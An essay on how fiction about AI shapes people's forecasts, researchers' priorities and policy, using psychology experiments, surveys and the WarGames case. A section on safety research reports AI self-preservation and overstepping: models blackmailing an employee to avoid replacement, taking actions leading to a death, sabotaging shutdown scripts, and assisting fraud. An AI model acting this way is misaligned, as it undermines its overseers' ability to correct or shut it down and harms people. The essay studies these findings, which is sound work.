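In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to words that begin with K, for example, being much easier to think of than words with K third, such as "acknowledge" or "joke".

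The letters are not ideal evidence. Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and Tversky and Kahneman picked their five from these. Someone who correctly sensed that most consonants are more common at the start of words would have given the same wrong answers without searching their memory for examples.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. People heard a recorded list of 39 names, for example 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

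Later research supports the idea that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, and not only by how many they recall. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, 28 students estimated how often everyday things happen. They gave the lowest estimates when they thought something irrelevant was making examples easier to recall, presumably because they then discounted the ease. Difficulty recalling examples can also make people doubt a conclusion. People who have to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness, which is hard, afterwards rate themselves as less assertive than people who list twelve examples of their own unassertiveness. A student who struggles to describe a good future with AI might take that difficulty as a sign that such a future is unlikely.

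How easily people can imagine an unlikely event also seems to affect how much weight they give it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

If people judge AI futures this way, they should overestimate the chance of sudden, violent ones, such as a robot war, and underestimate the chance of something closer to a quiet decline, such as a slow loss of human influence. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that people thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. People generally overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from quiet causes that kill one person at a time.

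Slovic and colleagues also write that a vivid film such as *Jaws* could seriously distort people's judgments of risk, but they did not test one. Tversky and Kahneman likewise appeal to their readers' own experience, suggesting that many will have felt nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about it. Availability has held up well as an account of how people estimate things they could in principle count, such as deaths or names on a list. People can't count machine takeovers, so applying these experiments to AI is a guess, though a reasonable one.

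Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how likely a seemingly unique event is by making up a story that leads from the present to the event and considering how plausible the story is. They add that one compelling story may keep others from coming to mind, especially stories with different outcomes. This interference could produce an imagination gap. They had no experiment of their own here either, and based the suggestion on earlier research in which people who had interpreted an unclear situation one way found it hard to see it another way.

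### Imagining an event and then judging it

Other psychologists asked people to imagine an event and then judge how likely it was. In Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major postseason game. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only pictured it.

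In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect with events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining these events also influenced what they later agreed to do.

In several experiments from those years, imagining an event made it seem more likely, but the effect had limits. In Carroll's study, imagining an exciting outcome for a football team made student fans think it more likely, but did not change their predictions of how many games the team would win. The experiments also used ordinary events. Everyone knew that either Carter or Ford could win the election, whereas many people doubt that a machine uprising could happen at all.

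The Budapest students had pictured a disaster in some detail and still put it a century or two away. This suggests that any effect of picturing it is too weak to overcome people's knowledge that they are describing a film. It doesn't refute Carroll, because the students had also imagined a good future, and they might have put the disaster even further off if they had never pictured it.

### The car that wouldn't start

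The experiment closest to the question about endings is in *Fault trees* (1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. They showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a version with three of the six branches missing.

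Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have counted them under "all other problems". For one of the shortened diagrams, Slovic and colleagues calculate that this category should have risen from 7.8 percent to 46.8 percent. It rose only to about 16 percent, and the students gave most of the missing share to the three causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

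Films about AI resemble the shortened diagram because they show rebellion, culling and merger in detail and little else. If people treat the films as they would the diagram, they will give these three familiar endings much of the probability that belongs to futures that films haven't shown.

Students who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. By the same reasoning, people who know only the ways AI goes wrong in films might underestimate the total danger, because the futures they don't think of include bad ones as well as good ones.

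An official-looking diagram of causes gives the impression that someone has thought of everything that matters, which may be why people put so little under "other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation alongside two others: that the missing causes don't come to mind, and that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to. If trust in the diagram is part of the reason, films should have a weaker effect than the diagram, because filmgoers don't assume that Hollywood has listed every possible future.

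### A worked example

The same thing could happen with AI. In an invented example, a woman who has seen all the famous films gives probabilities to four outcomes for the next century: rebellion, benevolent culling, merger and "anything else". Later she answers again, but the list now describes five futures in place of "anything else". For simplicity, these five include every outcome that "anything else" did.

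Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a way to calculate her answers. According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description gets a certain weight, depending on how much evidence for it comes to mind, and its probability is its share of the total:

probability = weight of the description ÷ (its weight + weight of all the alternatives)

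Suppose a person gives rebellion a weight of 8 and "anything else" only 5, because that phrase doesn't bring a picture to mind. The same person gives the five other futures a combined weight of 15 when they are described separately.

| Future | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 8 | 40% | 27% |
| Benevolent culling | 3 | 15% | 10% |
| Merger | 4 | 20% | 13% |
| Anything else | 5 | 25% | (now split up) |
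| AI remains a tool that people control | 4 | | 13% |
| AI stops improving | 3 | | 10% |
| Many AIs compete and none dominates | 3 | | 10% |
| People gradually lose influence | 3 | | 10% |
| Humans and AIs coexist for centuries | 2 | | 7% |

The total weight rises from 20 to 30, so the probability of rebellion falls from 40 percent (8 ÷ 20) to about 27 percent (8 ÷ 30). The three familiar endings together fall from 75 to 50 percent, and everything else rises from 25 to 50 percent. Her estimates changed because the longer list reminded her of futures she had overlooked, or made ones she already knew about seem more substantial, not because she learned anything new about AI.

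The two answers can't both be right, because the five futures cover exactly what "anything else" did, and both may be wrong. Whoever writes the list can also push the result in either direction. Splitting rebellion into five versions would have made rebellion look more likely. Some of the shift could come from people dividing their percentages evenly among the options listed. Someone with no opinion who did this would give the three familiar endings 75 percent on a list of four and 37.5 percent on a list of eight.

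Real doctors behaved much like the woman in the example. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 doctors at Stanford University the case of a young actress with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. These three conditions and "none of the above" together received 69 percent. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 percent, while ectopic pregnancy must have fallen only from about 19 to 15. A longer list can therefore lower the probability of one familiar answer much more than another, which the simple calculation above doesn't allow for.

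Naming more possibilities can also change what people recommend. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 percent of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 percent when it also named four more serious possibilities.

### When a longer list changes little

The effect is less dependable than these examples suggest. In *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), 32 experienced planners of searches for missing people considered an invented case of a lost deer hunter. Half of them estimated the chance that he had left the search area, then the chance of each of five specific ways he could have done so, and then the overall chance again. The chances they gave the five ways added up to 72 percent, but their overall estimate rose only from 19 to 22 percent.

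The planners evidently did not add up their figures, or did not believe the total. Including the other half, who went through the parts of the search area instead, only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate of the possibility they had just examined. If people respond to AI futures in the same way, describing five neglected ones might produce high estimates for each but barely change anyone's general outlook.

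In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming typical examples of a category didn't change how likely people judged it to be, but naming unusual examples made it seem less likely. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* suggests this may be because people think about the listed examples instead of the ones that would otherwise have come to mind. Someone who mentions a strange utopia as an example of a good future with AI could therefore make good futures in general seem less likely.

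This is also the best support for interference in these experiments, because it implies that a named example can keep people from thinking of others. A famous film might likewise keep its viewers from thinking of other futures. But these experiments measured people's probability judgments. A test of the imagination gap would need to count how many different futures people could come up with after seeing one, and none of these experiments did that.

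### Other reasons good futures are hard to describe

Bad futures may be easier to describe than good ones, whatever the subject. A disaster has a cause, a moment when it strikes, and victims, but a good society is largely defined by the absence of things like wars and evictions, which doesn't leave much to narrate. One of the Budapest students thought that bad futures appear in more stories because they offer more potential for drama than happy ones. If storytellers find contentment hard to write about, students in an interview probably find it hard to describe too, and the films may be a result of this difficulty rather than its cause.

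Vicsek and Pinter could have checked this by asking about another subject with few famous films, such as the future of farming or of Budapest. If the students had described a ruined Budapest vividly but a thriving one in only a sentence, films about AI could hardly be the main explanation.

People can imagine some good events well, however. The people who imagined winning a contest had no trouble doing so, and Tversky and Kahneman mention winning the sweepstakes as an outcome people dwell on. Winning is a single event that happens to one person. A good society may be harder to imagine because it has no obvious climax and involves millions of people who want different things.

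Good futures may also be vague because people disagree about them, whereas almost everyone opposes extermination. Vicsek and Pinter warn that not everyone wants the same future and that visions of AI for everyone's benefit may mostly reflect the interests of wealthy countries. Many students in their interviews hoped that robots would take over tiresome work, but one described a world where machines do everything as her bad future, because people would sit at home feeling useless, as in *WALL-E*.

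Ideas of utopia also seem to vary between countries. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) cites a study in which the ideal of a society built on science and technology, with little emphasis on morality, was more common in China and Australia than in Britain and the United States. But disagreement between people doesn't fully explain why their utopias are vague. A student could describe her own ideal in detail even if her neighbour would hate it. She might stay vague because she hasn't made up her mind, or because "better health care" is a safe thing to tell a stranger.

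Experience is also part of the explanation. In the 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains could hardly imagine a flood unlike those they had seen, and treated the size of recent floods as a limit. The students' good futures, with their improved vacuum cleaners, seem similarly limited by experience. But their bad futures included machine dictatorships, which none of them had lived through. The detail must have come from somewhere else, and fiction is the obvious candidate. This is the best reason to think Vicsek and Pinter are at least partly right, because a general tendency to dwell on bad news would not by itself explain why so many students imagined the same robots.

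### What Americans expect of a world with sentient AI

If the familiar endings governed expectations as well as imagination, public forecasts should resemble them. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is one of the few to ask the public for forecasts about a distant future with AI. Pauketat and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,401 Americans from 2021 and 2023, in nationally representative samples. The survey told people to imagine a world in which AI sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, is widespread. It then asked for six forecasts about how humans would treat these AIs:

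- whether people would exploit their labour
- whether people would treat them cruelly
- whether people would use them as research subjects
- whether their welfare would be important
- whether people would campaign for their rights
- whether people would think it important to reduce the number of unhappy AIs

On average, people's expectations were neither clearly bleak nor clearly hopeful. All six forecasts varied with how much of a mind people saw in AI, how readily they attribute human traits to objects and animals, and their politics. If everyone had absorbed the same plot from films, their answers would probably have been more uniform, but a mixed average could also come from two groups that each expected a different film plot.

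The questions cover only the first half of a rebellion story such as *R.U.R.*, before the revolt begins. An American who expects cruelty towards AIs may be thinking of such a plot, or of how people treat farm animals. None of the six forecasts is about revolt, culling or merger, so they can't show whether people expect those endings. At most, they suggest that expectations are more varied than the plots of famous films, which fits what the Budapest students said when they were asked what they thought would happen instead of what they could imagine.

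The survey would also have missed any gap in imagination, because it gave respondents the futures to judge. Someone who would never have thought of a campaign on behalf of unhappy machines can still say how likely it is.

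## Whether AI researchers take their expectations and priorities from fiction

None of the students in Budapest was studying science or technology. People who build AI know more about what it can do, which may make them less likely to believe a film's version of it, but many of them also grew up on science fiction. If stories have influenced them, that could matter more than any influence on the public, because they decide what to build and which dangers to study.

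For *What AI researchers read*, the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They report that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community, communication, ethics, and thinking about the future societies AI might lead to.

Dillon's *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022) gives examples. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. Another, who works on computers that respond to emotion, thought Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people. Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a real-life version of their character Susan Calvin. On ethics, one interviewee mentioned *Madame Bovary*,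 and another said Andrei Tarkovsky's films were better for thinking about minds than the philosophical literature. For possible futures, interviewees turned to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and the Bloomsbury group of English writers and artists, whose lives seemed a model for a world without work.

A shared taste in books can also unite a profession. One major British research centre has named two of its common areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher took this to mean she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such habits may put off people with other tastes, since the favourite stories seem to be mostly by white British and American men.

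Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their work a pilot study, and its twenty interviews can show that these influences exist but not how common or strong they are. Being interviewed about their reading also encourages people to find some use for it, and someone who loves Banks may overrate his influence on their research. Researchers mentioned *The Terminator* mainly as something they had to deal with when talking to the public, either as an example or as a starting point for explaining why their work is nothing like it. Dillon gives no example of a researcher who expects a machine revolt because of a story.

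### Inspiration, goals and forecasts

A story can draw someone into a field without persuading them that its ending will come true. In a 2022 survey of 239 astronomers and space scientists in Britain, 93 percent liked or loved science fiction and 69 percent thought it had influenced their life or career choices, according to *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022). Fans may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate these figures. Even if the figures are right, astronomers who chose the subject because of *Star Trek* needn't expect its future to come true, just as AI researchers who started with Asimov needn't expect robots to revolt.

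Scientists can also be influenced by reading that isn't about robots. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work.

Stories can also suggest something to build, though Dillon thinks documented cases are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. One of her examples is Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, who tried unsuccessfully for six months with scientists at a national laboratory to design a space elevator like the one in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) examined 52 publications on how people interact with computers. Some of the passages it quotes are little more than comparisons, such as a remark that the driverless car in an old television series is no longer science fiction.

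OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on the day in May 2024 when the company presented a chatbot that could hold a natural spoken conversation. He was evidently thinking of the AI companions in the film *Her* and not of its ending, in which they leave.

Other people do take the ending as a goal. *My AI reading list* (2025), a post on the blog Educating Silicon, suggests that most of us are "aiming towards or away from things we read as teenagers". It says the Culture is by far the most common answer when people describe a good future with AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses a Culture novel, *The Player of Games*, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the good AI could do. He also complains there that people who talk about radical AI futures often sound too much like science fiction.

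Critics think the AI industry misreads science fiction. The Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 podcast episode *Building Worlds Through Better Reading (with Reo Eveleth)* (2025) starts from the complaint that AI's boosters claim to love science fiction but keep taking the wrong lessons from it. In Nautilus, the novelist Charles Stross says that most fiction about technology that could really exist is a warning. He names *Snow Crash* as a future people could build but absolutely shouldn't. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold would use science fiction for brainstorming but not for product development, because it rewards drama over sensible problem solving.

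Some leading scientists have cited fiction in their forecasts, but the clearest examples are older than the famous films. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

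Turing gave reasons for his conclusion and used the novel as a comparison, so he wasn't generalizing from fictional evidence in Yudkowsky's sense. Good's remark, by contrast, suggests that novelists had kept considering a question that most scientists ignored.

Ideas also pass from scientists to storytellers. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Alex Garland drew on a book by Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, when he wrote *Ex Machina*, according to Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017). A researcher's fears may therefore resemble one of these films because the filmmakers took ideas from researchers.

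### Whether safety research follows the rebellion template

Research on AI systems that resist being switched off is the part of AI safety that most resembles *Terminator 2*. If researchers had simply borrowed the film's plot, their argument should depend on a machine that becomes self-aware and fears for its life.

The concern that an AI would resist being switched off rests on instrumental convergence rather than on fiction. Steve Omohundro illustrated the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess, which it can't do if somebody unplugs it. Suppose an AI is certain to finish its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Disabling the switch raises its chance of finishing from 80 percent to 100 percent, so an AI whose only goal is to finish will disable the switch, whatever the task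 is.

Later work looked for a way out. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues consider an AI that wants to do what its user wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is thinking about an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 40 percent chance of costing the user 10. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the user decide whether to switch it off:

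- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the user: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the user will stop the action if it is harmful, so the AI has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the AI is certain it is right and weakens if the user often makes mistakes. Neither calculation depends on anything from a film, and a machine that waits because it is unsure what people want would not make a good villain.

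The best-known experiments draw more on storytelling. In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models would do when they had a goal, access to a company's emails and reason to expect that they would be replaced. In one version, the emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a more extreme experiment, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and thought it even less probable than the blackmail scenario.

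The prompt gives a threatened machine a guilty secret to exploit, which would make a good start for a thriller. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of how it dealt with the problem, suggests that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. It also quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so. This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument, but the model could have learned the argument from people who write about AI safety, so its reasoning isn't independent confirmation.

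In a plainer experiment, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had models work through simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade suggested that training may have rewarded the model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. That explanation does not involve fictional AIs such as Skynet.

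By 2026 some of this research had moved further from the films. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail tests, describes failures in which models sabotage code, assist fraud, mislabel things and coach whistleblowers. An AI that helps somebody commit fraud is hardly rebelling, so researchers looking only for scenes from *2001* would probably not have tested for it.

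If nobody had made a film about AI, the argument about the chess robot would be just as strong, and Palisade could have run the same experiment. Anthropic might have staged its test differently. Some people might never have entered the field, or might have worked on another problem first, and the rest would have needed longer to explain their work to outsiders. The models themselves might also have behaved differently, because they learned from text that includes the films' plots.

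### Problems that are harder to film

Even if the shutdown argument doesn't depend on fiction, films could have influenced when researchers took it up and how much time they spent on it. A slow loss of human influence is a good comparison because it has no villain and doesn't happen on a particular date.

The idea of gradually losing control to machines is old. In *Erewhon*, the novel Turing cited, a professor argues that machines are gaining ground because people spend more and more of their lives tending them. Turing's example was therefore closer to gradual dependence than to a robot war. But researchers did formal work on off switches before Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control in 2019, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the problem by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, came out only in 2025.

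We'd expect that order if researchers were following the films, but ease of testing could also explain it. Someone can find out in an afternoon whether a model will disable a script, but a society loses influence over many years and through many institutions, which no laboratory can reproduce in an experiment.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, of whom 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Fewer researchers named alignment and control (4.0 percent), existential risk (3.4 percent) or disempowerment (1.0 percent). One respondent wrote that the danger wasn't something like HAL or Skynet but people who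 use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

A minority of AI researchers put the rebellion ending first, and even fewer put gradual loss of influence first. The gap is a little misleading, because another 3.3 percent wrote about lost jobs or overreliance on AI, and some of them may have had parts of gradual loss of influence in mind. Respondents also gave only their top worry, so a researcher who thinks extinction quite possible might still have answered "misinformation", which is happening now. Only 7.6 percent of the people invited took part, and the survey came before the blackmail and shutdown experiments.

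Among researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment in their answers, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. People who expect powerful machines have reason to worry more about them. Science fiction might have contributed to that expectation, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask the researchers what they had read.

Fiction could also make humans' gradual loss of influence seem harmless. Educating Silicon notes that people in the Culture are in some sense disempowered, even though they live well. Someone who has seen the Culture as a goal since adolescence may see handing over control as part of reaching it.

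### Stories in the training data

Fiction has directly created one research priority, because some researchers now worry that AI models learn to behave like the AIs in stories. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one theory in which the model learns many characters during pretraining, and the later training selects and refines one of them. If the AIs in the pretraining text mostly deceive people or rebel, the model may fall back on that behaviour in situations its later training didn't cover.

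Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes it as a concern that emerged within the past year.

Anthropic thinks this happened in its blackmail tests, and blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Kutasov and colleagues have two kinds of evidence. In a related test, Claude behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character its developers had trained. And when they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with invented stories about admirable AIs that weren't about blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

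But good stories might also improve a model that had picked up its bad behaviour from crime novels or office emails, so an improvement doesn't show that science fiction was the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Silicon Canals (2026) presented this as a proven cause, then published a correction in October.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a better test by training small models from scratch on different text. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with villains such as HAL. Two more got the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands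 of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its answers. Examples of good AI behavior had a far larger effect than examples of bad behavior, which made no difference in scenarios they hadn't covered. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the models in the first and third rows were closer to guessing than to consistently misbehaving. Once all four models had received the same further training as assistants, the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

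The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as novels, and the artificial documents included papers and articles as well as science fiction. Many of the test scenarios came from writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion, it helped much less than the documents written for the purpose. They suggest this is because stories spend too many words on scenery and other characters. The other documents may also have helped more because they resembled the test.

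AI models can pick up harmful behavior from fictional characters who aren't AIs. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model did the same in 16 percent of conversations where the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent.

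Models in the same study were also more likely to copy characters who resembled them. In one experiment, a model copied a helpful character's odd habit about 50 percent of the time and a dismissive character's about 10 percent. If this holds for novels and films, HAL would be a worse influence on a chatbot than Skynet, because HAL is courteous and conversational while Skynet rarely talks to anyone. This is a guess, since the stories were short, artificial and nearly plotless, and the models read them after pretraining.

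Proposed remedies include removing stories about rogue AI from the training text, labelling them as bad examples, and writing many stories about good AIs. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* thinks none of this would help much, because a capable AI would have good reason to avoid being switched off whatever it had read. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. In the article's most direct case, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had read transcripts from Anthropic's own safety research rather than a novel or film script.

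## Whether the endings reach public policy

Presidents and legislators watch films too, and a president worried by one can have officials look into it the following week. A story could influence policy by getting officials to discuss a danger they had ignored, by supplying the words and images they use to discuss it, or by changing which measures they choose.

Each kind of influence requires different evidence. Dates and meeting minutes can show that an official saw a film, raised the subject and got work started on it. Speeches and headlines can show where people got their images. It is much harder to establish that a story affected which measures officials chose, because that requires some sign that they would have chosen differently without it. Few officials would put in writing that a film persuaded them, so a document that doesn't mention a film is only weak evidence that none had an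 influence.

### *WarGames* and computer security

The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983). In the film, the American military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because some silo officers refused to launch during a drill. A teenager looking for new games dials into the computer and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from reality and prepares to launch. It stops only after simulating every possible nuclear war and finding that nobody wins.

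President Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' Saturday film evenings. He tells the story in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*.

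The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what happened next from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Four days after the screening, at a meeting about nuclear arms with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) concludes that the film directly influenced policy, and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction doing so.

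The record does support an influence on the agenda. Experts had known for years that computer networks were insecure without getting a president's attention, but *WarGames* worried Reagan. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber war, describes a 1967 paper in which the computer scientist Willis Ware warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network, a forerunner of the internet, begged his superiors not to burden the project with security, which he compared to telling the Wright brothers that their first plane had to carry twenty passengers. Thirteen years later, Lasker and his co-writer on *WarGames* asked Ware whether a teenager could dial into a military computer. Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD, the command in the film, told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home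 at weekends. The film therefore drew on a warning from an expert that the government had neglected.

Reagan also used the film sensibly. He asked someone who could find out whether the computers were vulnerable, instead of generalizing from fictional evidence and concluding from the plot that they were.

It is less clear that NSDD-145 depended on Reagan's question. A draft in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), comes with a note on its origin. A National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, 1983, less than three months after Reagan asked his question. By early September, its draft also covered computers, which the note describes as a significant change of scope.

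We would expect that addition if the president's question had reached the drafters, but they had other reasons to make it. About two years earlier, the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason, that the distinction between telecommunications and computers was starting to disappear. Neither the draft nor the published part of the directive mentions a film. The government would probably have extended its policy to computers eventually, but *WarGames* may have led it to do so earlier.

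There is no sign that the film influenced the directive's most disputed measure, which put the director of the NSA in charge of securing these systems. Kaplan attributes the measure to the directive's main author, Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst who knew that the agency could both break into computers and protect them. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, an official document, questioned whether a military agency should have such a role. Congress shared this doubt, and its new law gave a civilian agency responsibility for unclassified civilian systems and limited the NSA to technical help, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics, and that when it returned in the 1990s, senior officials were shocked by a threat they thought was new.

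The directive also responded to the beginning of *WarGames*, not its ending. The film offers at least two lessons: keep intruders out of military computers, and don't let a computer decide whether to launch missiles. The White House acted on the first, but only the second concerns AI. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who commanded the real base, liked the second lesson because the Pentagon kept pressing him to take people out of the decision to save time. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the government put more people back into the process after Reagan saw the film, but he cited no order or official to support this.

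Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, remembers it as sobering. But he denies that films changed the president's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying Reagan had formed those opinions long before. A loyal aide has reason to say so, but his account fits the documents. *WarGames* led Reagan to ask about computer security, on which he probably had no settled view.

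Congress mainly used *WarGames* to illustrate hacking. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in the oral history that committees working on the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from the film and heard it described as realistic. Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions* likewise says that the first major political debate about hacking focused on the film. But a House subcommittee was already considering computer crime in September 1982, more than eight months before the film came out, at a hearing later published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984).

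Real hackers were also in the news in the summer of 1983, when the FBI caught a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and elsewhere. That November the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, told his staff in *Computer Security Within NSA* (1983) that the "recent wave of publicity" made it a good time to restate his commitment to computer security. He didn't say how much of the publicity he attributed to Hollywood, and it would be hard to separate the effect of films from that of the real break-ins.

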